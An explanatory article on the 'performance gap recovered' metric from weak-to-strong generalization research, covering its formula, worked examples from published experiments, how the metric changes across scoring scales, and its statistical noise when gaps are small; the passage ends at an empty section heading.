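# Performance gap recovered: measuring how much of a strong model's ability weak supervision brings out

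## What does performance gap recovered measure?

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score for experiments in which a weak AI model trains a stronger one. A score of 0 means the stronger model does as well on the test as the weak model that supplied its training labels, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), introduced the score to measure how much of a capable model's ability a much less capable supervisor can bring out. The researchers used the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for the effect they found, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and ends up more accurate than the weaker model. The term now covers the whole line of research.

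### The experiment

The setup requires a task with known right answers and two pretrained models, one small and one large. A pretrained language model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing, but nobody has yet adapted it to a particular task. Finetuning is the shorter round of further training that adapts it. The experimenter then does four things:

1. Finetune the small model on correct labels, the ground truth. This gives the weak supervisor.
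2. Have the weak supervisor predict labels for examples that it did not train on. These predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
3. Finetune the large model on the weak labels. This gives the strong student.
4. Finetune a second copy of the large model on the ground truth. This gives the strong ceiling.

The experimenter then gives all three finetuned models the same test and scores their answers against the ground truth. The scores are W for the weak supervisor, S for the strong student and C for the strong ceiling.

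For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues took 22 public datasets on subjects from ethics to common-sense reasoning to the sentiment of tweets. They turned each one into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of both answers, so guessing scores 50%. They split each dataset in half, keeping questions about the same passage together, then trained the supervisor on the first half and had it label the second. The split matters because a supervisor can memorise the right answers to its own training questions. If it labelled those questions, the student would train on something close to the ground truth.

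Developers shape chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell good outputs from bad. They may be unable to check a million lines of complicated code written by a model, to use the paper's example. In 2023 there was no broadly superhuman model to test solutions on, so the paper's experiments instead train a large model on a small model's flawed labels. The small model stands in for the human, and the large model for a system more capable than its supervisor. Because the right answers are known, the experimenters can check afterwards how well the supervision worked. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls this a simple analogy and acknowledges that it is imperfect,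 because future models may imitate human errors more easily than current strong models imitate the errors of weak ones.

A student can beat its supervisor even though training pushes it to reproduce the weak labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the large model already learned a good representation of the task in pretraining, so the labels only need to bring out an ability it has. How far the student follows the supervisor's mistakes depends on how easy they are to learn. The team tested this on science questions, using simple linear classifiers in place of full models. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could copy it exactly, and the student barely improved on it. In another, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as those in the first version. These random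 mistakes had no pattern to learn, and the student scored well above the accuracy of its labels.

### The score

PGR, or P for short, is the student's gain over the supervisor as a share of the gain that was available:

P = (S − W) / (C − W)

The numerator is the absolute gain, in the units of the test, and the denominator is the gap, G. Rearranging the formula gives S = W + P × G, so S lies a fraction P of the way from the supervisor's score to the ceiling.

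At P = 0 the student does no better than its supervisor, as happens when it imitates the supervisor perfectly. Burns and colleagues produced almost exactly this result by adding to every prompt a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer, which made imitation trivial. Average PGR under plain finetuning was 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the same tasks without the added sentence.

A PGR of 1 means the student does as well with flawed labels as the same model does with correct ones. If the ceiling model gets 80% of the test right, a student with a PGR of 1 also gets 80%, so a PGR of 1 need not mean a high score. Burns and colleagues intuitively treat the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows", but this is accurate only to the extent that the ceiling model's training brought out what it knows.

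A PGR of 0.5 means the student's score is halfway between the supervisor's and the ceiling's, but it doesn't show which questions the student got right. On an invented test of 1,000 questions, for example, the supervisor might answer 600 correctly, the ceiling 900 and the student 750. The student may have kept all of the supervisor's right answers and corrected 150 of its mistakes, or it may have corrected 200 and missed 50 questions that the supervisor got right. PGR is 0.5 in both cases because it depends only on the totals.

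Raw accuracy on its own is nearly impossible to interpret in this setting, though it would be simpler to report. In each of the three invented experiments below, the student scores 75%.

| Illustration | W | S | C | Absolute gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75 | 90 | 15 points | 0.50 |
| B | 73 | 75 | 93 | 2 points | 0.10 |
| C | 66 | 75 | 76 | 9 points | 0.90 |

In B, the weak labels left most of the strong model's ability unused, while in C they worked almost as well as correct labels would have. The absolute gain solves part of the problem because it accounts for the supervisor's performance, but it doesn't reflect how much there was to gain. The 9 points gained in C are nearly all of the possible gain, while the 15 points in A are half.

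Because PGR is a ratio of two differences, the units cancel, and experimenters can compute it from any test score. Burns and colleagues used accuracy, which in their chess experiment meant the share of puzzles where the model found the best first move. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the language experiments on openly released models, used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Error rates give the same PGR as accuracies because both differences change sign.

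### The ImageNet figures by hand

An appendix to the 2023 paper describes a small image-recognition experiment that is useful for checking the arithmetic. The task is to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. The weak supervisor is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong models are two networks trained on unlabelled images with a method called DINO. One is a ResNet-50 and the other is a ViT-B/8, a larger and newer design. Burns and colleagues froze these networks rather than finetuning them, and trained a linear probe on top of each. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the network's internal representation of an image as its input. They used 40,000 images to train the probes and another 10,000 to test them.

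| Strong model | W | S | C | S − W | C − W | PGR as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 41.5% |

For ResNet-50, the performance gap recovered is 4.1 / 7.1, or 57.7%. The reported figure is 57.8%, presumably because the team used unrounded scores. A student score of 60.7003 instead of 60.7 would be enough to raise the result to 57.8%. For ViT-B/8, 7.6 / 18.3 gives 41.5%, as reported.

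The ViT-B/8 student is a better classifier than the ResNet-50 student and gained almost twice as many points over AlexNet. Its PGR is lower because PGR measures the gain as a share of the possible gain, and the ViT-B/8 student's ceiling is 11.2 points higher. With correct labels, the ViT-B/8 student would have gained another 10.7 points, while the ResNet-50 student would have gained only another 3.

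The experiment also addresses an objection to the language results. Large language models have read a great deal of human writing, some of it close to the test questions, so their abilities may be artificially easy to bring out. The DINO networks saw no classification labels in pretraining, and the students built on them still recovered about half the gap. The experiment was small and used a single supervisor, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to answers picked up in pretraining.

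### Older scores of the same form

Researchers were dividing a gain by the available gap well before 2023. In domain adaptation, a model is trained on one kind of data and used on another that has no labels. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) used a network trained without the new data as a lower bound and one trained on the new data with its labels as an upper bound. Beside each accuracy, they reported the share of this gap that their method covered. When they moved from plain handwritten digits to digits blended into colour photographs, accuracy rose from 57.49% to 81.49%, with an upper bound of 98.91%, so the method covered 24.00 of 41.42 points, or 57.9%. When they moved from computer-generated numbers to photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose only from 86.65% to 90.48%, but the upper bound was 92.44%, so the method covered a larger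 share of the gap, 3.83 of 5.79 points, or 66.1%.

Ganin and Lempitsky's measure uses the same arithmetic as PGR but a different zero point. Their zero is the score of the network without their method, so any positive share is an improvement over not using the method. In PGR, zero is the score of a smaller model, which the strong model may already beat when simply prompted, without finetuning.

A percentage of "the gap" is therefore not always a PGR, even in the paper that defined it. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72%, and full finetuning on correct labels averaged 82%. Finetuning the model on weak labels and then training a probe on correct ones gave 78%, which they describe as closing 60% of the gap. They calculated that figure from these three scores, without using the weak supervisor's score.

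### What OpenAI reported in 2023

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. With plain finetuning on weak labels, the student beat its supervisor in almost every pairing, but the share of the gap it recovered varied a lot from task to task.

On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was far smaller than the student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. The paper reports that GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovers about half the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size, and it fell as the student grew. Results were weakest for reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. PGR there was roughly 10% and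 almost never above 20%. This is discouraging because reward modelling is itself part of RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further work would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

They also tried to raise the score, and one attempt produced the best-known figure. Plain finetuning penalises the student whenever it departs from the weak label, so the team added a second term, an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even where the supervisor disagrees. The training target becomes, in effect, a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer. The weight on the student's answer rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR across the 22 tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

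That jump applies to only part of the results. It starts at 25%, lower than the "about half" given in the summary, because PGR on these tasks rises with the size of the supervisor, and this supervisor was the smallest. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning. The team also checked its methods against the ground truth many times during development, so the result could be a product of tuning, but this is less likely because it kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

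Later work supports the basic effect better than it supports the confidence loss. EleutherAI used a model with half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5 0.5B) to supervise one with 8 billion (Llama 3 8B), and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. The confidence loss beat plain finetuning on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is weak evidence against the confidence loss, because EleutherAI estimated that its two models fall in the range of sizes where the 2023 results had also shown little benefit.

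*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the setup and the formula as the pipeline that later work has adopted. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, use the same 0 and 1 to grade research that AI agents do on their own. On a dataset of chat preferences, a task close to the one where OpenAI had recovered about 10%, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97.

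## When can two PGR values be compared?

The 0 and the 1 of PGR are the scores of two particular models on a particular test, so the scale changes when an experimenter swaps either model or the test. It can also change when only the way of scoring the answers differs. The values of 0.10 for OpenAI's reward models, 0.23 for hand-tuned methods and 0.97 for AI agents therefore cannot be read as three points on one scale.

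### Rescaling the test score

Suppose an experimenter replaces every test score x with ax + b, where a and b are fixed numbers and a is not zero. The numerator of PGR becomes

(aS + b) − (aW + b) = a(S − W)

and the denominator becomes a(C − W) in the same way. The b disappears in the subtraction and the a in the division, so P stays exactly where it was.

Error rate is a rescaling of this kind, with a = −1 and b = 100, because it equals 100 minus accuracy. Chance-corrected accuracy is another. Its formula is (x − r) / (1 − r), where x is accuracy and r is the accuracy of guessing, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. On a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of both answers, r is 0.5 and the corrected score is 2x − 1. For example, if the accuracies for W, S and C are 60%, 75% and 90%, the corrected scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and PGR is 0.50 either way. Guessing gets half of OpenAI's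 language questions right and far fewer of its chess puzzles, but correcting for this would not change any PGR value on either task. This requires the same correction for all three models. Some statistics estimate the chance level from how often each model answers "yes", and these can change PGR when a test has unequal numbers of the two answers.

Theoretical papers often write PGR in a form that looks different. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, analyse weak-to-strong training for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of choosing an answer. They score each model by its excess risk (ER), the expected squared distance between its prediction and the true value, and define

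PGR = (ER of supervisor − ER of student) / (ER of supervisor − ER of ceiling).

The order of subtraction is reversed because a lower risk is better. Multiplying all three risks by −1 restores the usual formula, so this is the same quantity. Noise in the test labels makes no difference either, because it adds the same expected amount to every model's squared error, and that amount cancels like any other constant b.

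Taking a square root can change PGR because it is not a linear rescaling. In an invented age-guessing task, the root mean squared errors might be 10 years for the supervisor, 8 for the student and 5 for the ceiling, which gives a PGR of 2/5, or 0.40. The mean squared errors are then 100, 64 and 25, which gives a PGR of 36/75, or 0.48. The two PGR values differ even though both measures rank the three models in the same order.

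### Accuracy, log-odds, ROC AUC and loss

PGR also changes when accuracy is converted to log-odds. An accuracy of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1 that an answer is right, 75% means 3 to 1, and 90% means 9 to 1. If W, S and C are 60, 75 and 90, the student's odds are twice the supervisor's and the ceiling's are six times the supervisor's. PGR is therefore ln 2 / ln 6, or about 0.39, on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.50 on accuracy.

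One argument for computing PGR on log-odds is that on the accuracy scale, a move from 50% to 51% counts as much as a move from 98% to 99%, although the second halves the number of errors. The log-odds scale stretches the top of the range, so when the supervisor is above 50%, a student between its supervisor and its ceiling always gets a lower PGR on log-odds than on accuracy. The two scales weight a percentage point differently, and neither gives the true PGR.

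Some things survive the change of scale. A student level with its supervisor still gets 0, and a student level with its ceiling still gets 1. If several students share a supervisor and a ceiling, their order stays the same too. Across tasks, it can flip:

| Illustration | W | S | C | PGR on accuracy | PGR on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Task 2 | 52 | 59.5 | 68 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

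Weak supervision seems to have worked better on task 1 than on task 2 if the experimenter reports accuracy, but worse with log-odds.

Accuracy can be converted to log-odds, but not to the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which EleutherAI used in its replication. ROC AUC measures only how well the model ranks "yes" examples above "no" examples, whereas accuracy depends on which side of a cut-off, usually 0.5, each predicted probability falls.

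The same student's PGR on accuracy and PGR on ROC AUC can differ widely. In an extreme case, a student gives every "yes" example a probability of 0.9 and every "no" example a probability of 0.6. Its ordering is perfect, so its ROC AUC is 1. But both probabilities are above 0.5, so it answers "yes" to everything, and its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%. If its supervisor's accuracy is 70%, the student has a negative PGR on accuracy and a PGR of at least 1 on ROC AUC.

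PGR computed from loss also depends on the models' confidence. Cross-entropy loss, the usual training penalty for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, averaged over the test. In the illustration with accuracies of 60, 75 and 90, if each model's confidence in every answer equals its accuracy, the losses are 0.673, 0.562 and 0.325, and PGR is 0.32. If the student still gets 75% right but is 99% confident in every answer, its 25 confident mistakes per hundred questions raise its loss to 1.159. Its PGR then falls to −1.40, although both students have a PGR of 0.50 when it is computed from accuracy.

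Students do differ in confidence in practice. The auxiliary confidence loss trains the student to give confident answers, so a PGR computed from test loss could make the method look much worse than the accuracy-based figures that Burns and colleagues published for it. For the same reason, their language results can't be compared directly with EleutherAI's, even on the same datasets. EleutherAI also left out four datasets, three of them on ethics, because all three models scored above 0.999 ROC AUC on them. Both groups found that students usually beat their supervisors, and that agreement doesn't depend on comparing the sizes of the two effects.

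### When PGR and the absolute gain disagree

The right score for comparing two students depends on the question. In the ImageNet experiment, the ViT-B/8 student gained more points than the ResNet-50 student (7.6 against 4.1) but had a lower PGR (41.5% against 57.8%). The ViT-B/8 student is the better choice for someone who needs an image classifier, but ResNet-50's higher PGR shows that weak labels came closer to working as well as correct labels for that model.

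The usual argument against raw gains is that they depend on where a model starts. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) makes this argument about a model that trains on its own output. The researchers wanted to know whether training had helped most with the kind of problem the model was worst at. Because a low starting score leaves more room to improve, the same effort can yield more points, so they divided each gain by the distance between the starting score and a perfect one. They suspected that low scores might rise faster even after this correction, so they also tracked another kind of problem with a similarly low starting score as a control.

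Their measure ranks the ImageNet students in the same order as the absolute gain. Both students start from AlexNet's 56.6%, which leaves 43.4 points to a perfect score. The ViT-B/8 student closed 17.5% of that distance and the ResNet-50 student closed 9.4%. PGR reverses the ranking because it divides each student's gain by the distance to its own strong model's ceiling, rather than by the same 43.4 points for both.

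Starting points matter in real data too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of openly released models on 15 of the 2023 language tasks. They measured each student's gain from its own accuracy before training. Students gained more when their mistakes overlapped less with their supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. After the researchers controlled for the initial difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. A good part of the original relationship therefore reflected how far apart the two models had been at the start.

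### How W, S and C each move PGR

A little calculus gives the effect of a small change in each score, with the other two held fixed:

| One more point on | Change in P | Illustration: W = 60, S = 75, C = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| S | +1/G | +0.03 |
| C | about −P/G | −0.02 |
| W | about −(1 − P)/G | −0.02 |

The three rates add up to zero, since adding a point to every score leaves P unchanged.

A better student raises PGR, but a better supervisor lowers it unless the student improves enough to offset the change. For example, if W = 60, S = 75 and C = 90, P is 15/30, or 0.50. If a better supervisor scores 70 and the student stays at 75, P drops to 5/20, or 0.25, even though neither model got worse. The student would have had to reach 80 to keep P at 0.50.

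Dong and colleagues trained several image models to estimate people's ages from photographs and used each one to supervise the same stronger model. As they gave the supervisors more labelled photographs, PGR tended to fall. In their theory, part of a supervisor's error comes from noise in the labels it trained on, which the student is good at removing. More labelled data shrinks that part, so more of the remaining error comes from the limits of the models' features, which the student does not reliably remove. The student can become more accurate even as PGR falls.

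This makes PGR a poor guide to choosing a supervisor, and the absolute gain has the same weakness. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct a small mathematical example with two supervisors and a student that can represent only some components of the correct answer. The student drops any error that lies outside those components and inherits the rest. Their definitions give these mean squared errors, where lower is better:

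| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Supervisor 2 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 | −1 | −0.44 |

Supervisor 1 has the higher gain and the higher PGR, but its student has almost twice the error of the other student. Its gain is larger because it makes a large mistake that the student cannot represent and therefore drops. The mistake raises the supervisor's error without raising the student's, so it increases the gain. Li and Cai prove that choosing among several supervisors to maximise the gain can leave the student arbitrarily worse off than the best choice would. S is the number to compare if the strong model is fixed and the aim is the best student.

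A higher ceiling also lowers PGR for an unchanged student. With W = 35 and S = 40, again invented, P is 5/15, or 0.33, when C is 50, and 5/45, or 0.11, when C is 80.

### Reading the 2023 scaling plots

Burns and colleagues plotted PGR against the size of the student, with a separate line for each supervisor. Along any one line, W is fixed while S and C both change. The lines went up on the language tasks and down on chess. Because PGR depends on C as well as S, these trends alone don't show that larger models learn more from weak labels about language and less about chess.

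In the accuracy plots for chess, student accuracy stayed roughly flat as the student grew when the supervisors were smallest. With larger supervisors the curve bent downward, and Burns and colleagues thought the largest students might even be getting worse. The ceiling rose, because larger models trained on correct moves solved more puzzles. PGR would therefore have fallen even if student accuracy had not declined at all, as in the illustration with the rising ceiling.

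A falling PGR line can therefore mean two things. After the same weak supervision, larger models may reach about the same chess accuracy as smaller ones, leaving their additional ability unused, or they may play worse than smaller ones. Both outcomes are bad for weak supervision, but the second is worse, and only the accuracy curves can distinguish them.

The rising lines on language tasks are stronger evidence than they look, at least where the ceiling rose too. For every point added to C, S has to rise by P points to keep P level, and by more than that for P to go up. Where the ceiling had already levelled off, any improvement in the student raises P.

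The same reasoning applies when the supervisor grows and the student stays the same size. PGR rose with supervisor size on both language and chess. A better supervisor lowers P if the student's score doesn't change, so the students must have improved by more than (1 − P) points for each point their supervisors gained. On chess, P was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, so this threshold was nearly one point.

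Burns and colleagues tried to stop the decline on chess with bootstrapping, which replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones. The weak supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, that model labelled puzzles for a second, larger one, and the second labelled puzzles for the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with student size instead of flattening, and PGR improved most for the largest students. In preliminary tests, the method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

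In bootstrapping, each step has its own supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR of a single step is not comparable with the PGR of the whole jump. Suppose the original supervisor scores 40, the ceilings of the three larger models are 50, 60 and 70, and every step has a PGR of 0.50. The students then score 45, 52.5 and 61.25. Measured from the original supervisor to the last ceiling, PGR is 21.25/30, or 0.71. A fair test of bootstrapping against plain finetuning therefore has to use the original W and the final C for both.

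### Which comparisons hold up

Two PGR values are directly comparable when they come from the same task, metric, supervisor and ceiling. PGR then ranks students exactly as their test scores do, and also shows how much of the gap remains. The 0.23 and 0.97 that Wen and colleagues report for people and agents on one dataset are directly comparable if both used the same supervisor and ceiling. OpenAI's 10% for reward modelling is not directly comparable with them, because it comes from a proprietary dataset and other models.

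When any of the four conditions fails, the reader needs W, S and C. Goel and colleagues report enough to work out the average of each. Their students averaged 75.1% before training and gained 7.4 points, while the supervisors were 4.1 points above that starting level and the ceilings 11.2 points above it. PGR is measured from the supervisor's level, so on these averages it is (7.4 − 4.1)/(11.2 − 4.1) = 3.3/7.1, or 46%. Dividing 7.4 by 11.2 would give 66%, but that measures the improvement from the students' starting level.

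Distances in points can be more useful than a ratio when there is more than one reasonable ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preference data from a different source than their training data. A strong model trained on correct labels from the test source scored 5.22 points higher on average than one trained on correct labels from the training source. Plain weak-to-strong training scored 1.15 points below the lower of these two ceilings, and a method called ANCHOR scored 0.23 points below it. ANCHOR therefore removes four-fifths of the shortfall from the lower ceiling, but only about a seventh of the shortfall from the higher one, reducing it from 6.37 points to 5.45.

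## How noisy is PGR when the gap is small?

Experimenters estimate W, S and C from a limited number of test items, using models that would turn out slightly different if retrained. When the gap is small, errors too minor to matter in the accuracies can cause large errors in PGR.

### The error formula

Let s, c and w be the chance errors in the three scores. The experimenter sees S + s, C + c and W + w, and computes

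measured P = (S − W + s − w) / (G + c − w)

Subtracting the true P gives the error. Because S − W equals P × G, the terms containing G cancel in the numerator, which leaves

error in P = [s − Pc − (1 − P)w] / (G + c − w)

This is exact. The first-order approximation drops c − w from the denominator, which is reasonable as long as the error in the measured gap is small compared with the gap itself. The error in P is then a weighted sum of the three errors, and the weights are the rates of change from the previous section: 1/G for S, −P/G for C and −(1 − P)/G for W. If the errors are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

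var(P) ≈ [var(S) + P² var(C) + (1 − P)² var(W)] / G²

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is proportional to 1/G. When the gap is ten times smaller, the same error in accuracy produces an error in PGR ten times larger.

The formula also shows which score is most worth measuring more precisely. If all three scores have the same variance and P is 0.5, the student's score accounts for two-thirds of the variance in P. Near P = 0, the supervisor's score matters about as much as the student's, and the ceiling's hardly matters. Near P = 1, the effects of the supervisor's and ceiling's scores are reversed.

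### How many test items are enough?

An accuracy of a, measured on n independent items, has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 1.26 percentage points for an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 items. If all three accuracies are near 80% and P is 0.5, the formula gives P a standard error of √1.5 × 1.26, or 1.55 points, divided by the gap. The last column of this illustration shows how many items would bring that standard error down to 0.05.

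| Gap | Standard error of P with 1,000 items | Items needed for 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.08 | 2,400 |
| 10 points | 0.15 | 9,600 |
| 5 points | 0.31 | 38,400 |
| 2 points | 0.77 | 240,000 |

A test with 1,000 items can distinguish a PGR of 0.5 from 0.2 when the gap is 20 points, but it cannot distinguish 0.5 from 0 or 1 when the gap is 2 points. The number of items needed is proportional to 1/G², where G is the gap, so a gap one-tenth the size requires a hundred times as many items.

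The ImageNet experiment had 10,000 test images but no published error bars. Putting its accuracies into the formula and treating the errors as independent gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points on the ResNet-50 student's PGR of 57.8% and about 3 on the ViT-B/8 student's 41.5%. The test set is the same size for both, and most of the difference comes from the gap, which is 7.1 points for the ResNet-50 student and 18.3 for the ViT-B/8 student.

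Both students clearly beat AlexNet. Their ranking by PGR is less certain, because the two values differ by 16.3 points, about 1.9 standard errors of the difference. This calculation overstates the uncertainty because it treats the models' errors as independent, which they are not really.

### The same spread, divided by different gaps

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published enough numbers in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* to show the amplification in real results. They trained strong students on labels from one or several weak supervisors, repeated each weak-to-strong run with three random seeds, and reported the mean and standard deviation. One task was to judge whether an answer to a science question is correct. The other was slot filling, in which a model picks out details such as a restaurant's name from a request to a home assistant. Slot filling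 was scored with F1, which gives partial credit for near misses.

| Task and supervisor | Gap | Student's score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, Pythia-1.4B | 0.213 | 0.775 ± 0.009 | 0.421 ± 0.042 |
| Slot filling, Pythia-1.4B | 0.068 | 0.702 ± 0.007 | 0.320 ± 0.095 |
| Slot filling, OPT-1.3B | 0.083 | 0.660 ± 0.059 | −0.066 ± 0.715 |

In the first row, 0.009 divided by 0.042 is about 0.21, which matches the gap. In the second row, the student's score varied slightly less from seed to seed, but its PGR varied more than twice as much because the gap was only a third as large. The OPT-1.3B student had an unusually wide spread of 5.9 points, and once divided by the gap, the result is almost useless for measuring how much ability the weak labels brought out.

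The ± values appear to leave out any variation in W and C. Cui and colleagues list a single score for each supervisor and each ceiling, and the published ± values match the student's standard deviation divided by a fixed gap. They also leave out the error from having a finite test set. The science test has 1,000 questions, and if each counts as one independent item, the formula gives a standard error of 0.076 for the PGR in the first row, nearly twice the published 0.042.

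In another respect, the ± overstates the uncertainty in the reported figure. It is a standard deviation, which describes how far a single run typically falls from the mean, while the reported figure is the mean of three runs. The standard error of that mean from student seeds is smaller by a factor of √3, or about 0.024. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

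A small gap also makes it harder to tell whether one method is better than another. The paper's Bayesian method, which combines labels from five supervisors, beat the best competing method by about 0.06 PGR on both tasks. If the runs are independent and only seed variation counts, that lead is about two standard errors on science questions, where the gaps averaged 19 points, but only about half a standard error on slot filling, where they averaged 8 points. Cui and colleagues add that their method won on all three seeds, but if the two methods were equally good, the Bayesian one would still win all three comparisons by chance one time in eight.

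Three slot-filling students then received a further round of training on preferences from the weak supervisors. Their F1 scores were 0.707, 0.733 and 0.733, and their PGRs were 0.490, 0.813 and 0.813. The first student scored only 2.6 F1 points below the others, but a reader who saw only the PGRs might think its run had failed.

### Test items, seeds and checkpoints

Adding test items reduces only part of the error. Results also depend on the training seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples and the initial values of any new weights. Training the same model on the same data with another seed gives a slightly different model. A larger test set makes the measurement of each model more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between them.

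*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested how much this matters in language-model finetuning by repeating a training recipe and changing only the seed. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually quote. The researchers had been reporting differences between recipes without first checking how much results varied between runs of the same recipe.

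Image classifiers can vary much less between seeds. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), Picard found in 2021 that the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points across 50 seeds. If S, C and W each varied that much between runs, the gap were 2 points and P were 0.5, seeds alone would still give PGR a standard error of 0.06. The 240,000 test items that reduce the sampling error to 0.05 would therefore leave the total error above 0.05, and the experimenter would also have to average over several training runs to reduce the error from seeds.

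The same paper's own measure, the share of inputs on which a classifier is provably robust to small changes, had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds. An estimate of seed noise from one setting may be hundreds of times too small for another, so each task and metric needs its own estimate.

Which models to retrain depends on what the PGR is meant to describe. To learn how well a student does with one particular supervisor, the experimenter can keep that supervisor's labels and retrain only the student and the ceiling. To make a claim about a kind of supervisor, such as models of a certain size, the experimenter also has to retrain the supervisor with new seeds. Each new supervisor then has to label the data again for a new student, because different mistakes in the labels may change what the student learns.

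Checkpoint choice adds another kind of error. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and experimenters often report one of these rather than the final model. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped training according to the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels, which requires no correct answers. They calculated that using the ground truth to choose when to stop would have made PGR about 10 percentage points higher than under their actual rule, and about 15 points higher than at the end of training. On reward modelling, stopping by ground truth improved PGR by about 5 points over the end of training.

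Part of this improvement is real. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it fitted the supervisor's mistakes, all within the first pass through the data. But some of the improvement may be luck. Burns and colleagues note that their best accuracies may be slightly overstated because the evaluations are noisy. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent error of 1.26 points. The highest of the ten will be about 1.9 points too high on average, which adds 0.10 to PGR at a 20-point gap and 0.97 at a 2-point gap. Real checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the bias would be smaller, but it is always upward and averaging over more runs does not remove it. Reporting the best of several seeds has the same effect.

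### Scoring the three models on the same items

Treating the errors in the supervisor, student and ceiling scores as independent usually overstates the test-set error in PGR. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, all three scores fall, and PGR does not change if they fall by the same amount. Weak-to-strong training ties the student's score more closely to the supervisor's, because the student learns from the supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues found that under plain finetuning, students consistently agreed with their supervisors on a large share of test items, often noticeably more than the supervisors got right.

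For correlated errors, the formula needs covariances, which measure how far two errors tend to move together:

var(P) ≈ [var(S) + P² var(C) + (1 − P)² var(W) − 2P cov(S, C) − 2(1 − P) cov(S, W) + 2P(1 − P) cov(C, W)] / G²

If the three scores have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation r, the standard error is its value for independent scores multiplied by √(1 − r). In the illustration with 1,000 items and a 2-point gap, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error from 0.77 to 0.55, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces it to 0.39. Pairing therefore lowers the number of items needed for a standard error of 0.05 from 240,000 to 120,000 at r = 0.5 and to 60,000 at r = 0.75, so 1,000 items are still too few.

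In the ImageNet ranking, a correlation of 0.5 would put the two PGRs about 2.7 standard errors apart instead of 1.9, enough for most researchers to accept the difference as real. We can't calculate the correlation from the published accuracies because they don't show which images each model got right.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish standard errors for their scores and, when they compare models, the correlations between scores. A reader could use these to calculate the error in PGR without the individual answers. The paper mainly covers comparisons of two models, whereas PGR involves three. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired analysis to any number of models by fitting a single statistical model to all their scores, with a separate term for the difficulty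 of each question.

Related test items carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, one for each answer they kept, and a model that misunderstands the question may get all of them wrong. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, notes that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the usual ones. Tripling the standard error at a 20-point gap would make PGR as noisy as it would be with the usual error at a gap of just under 7 points.

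### Resampling items and seeds together

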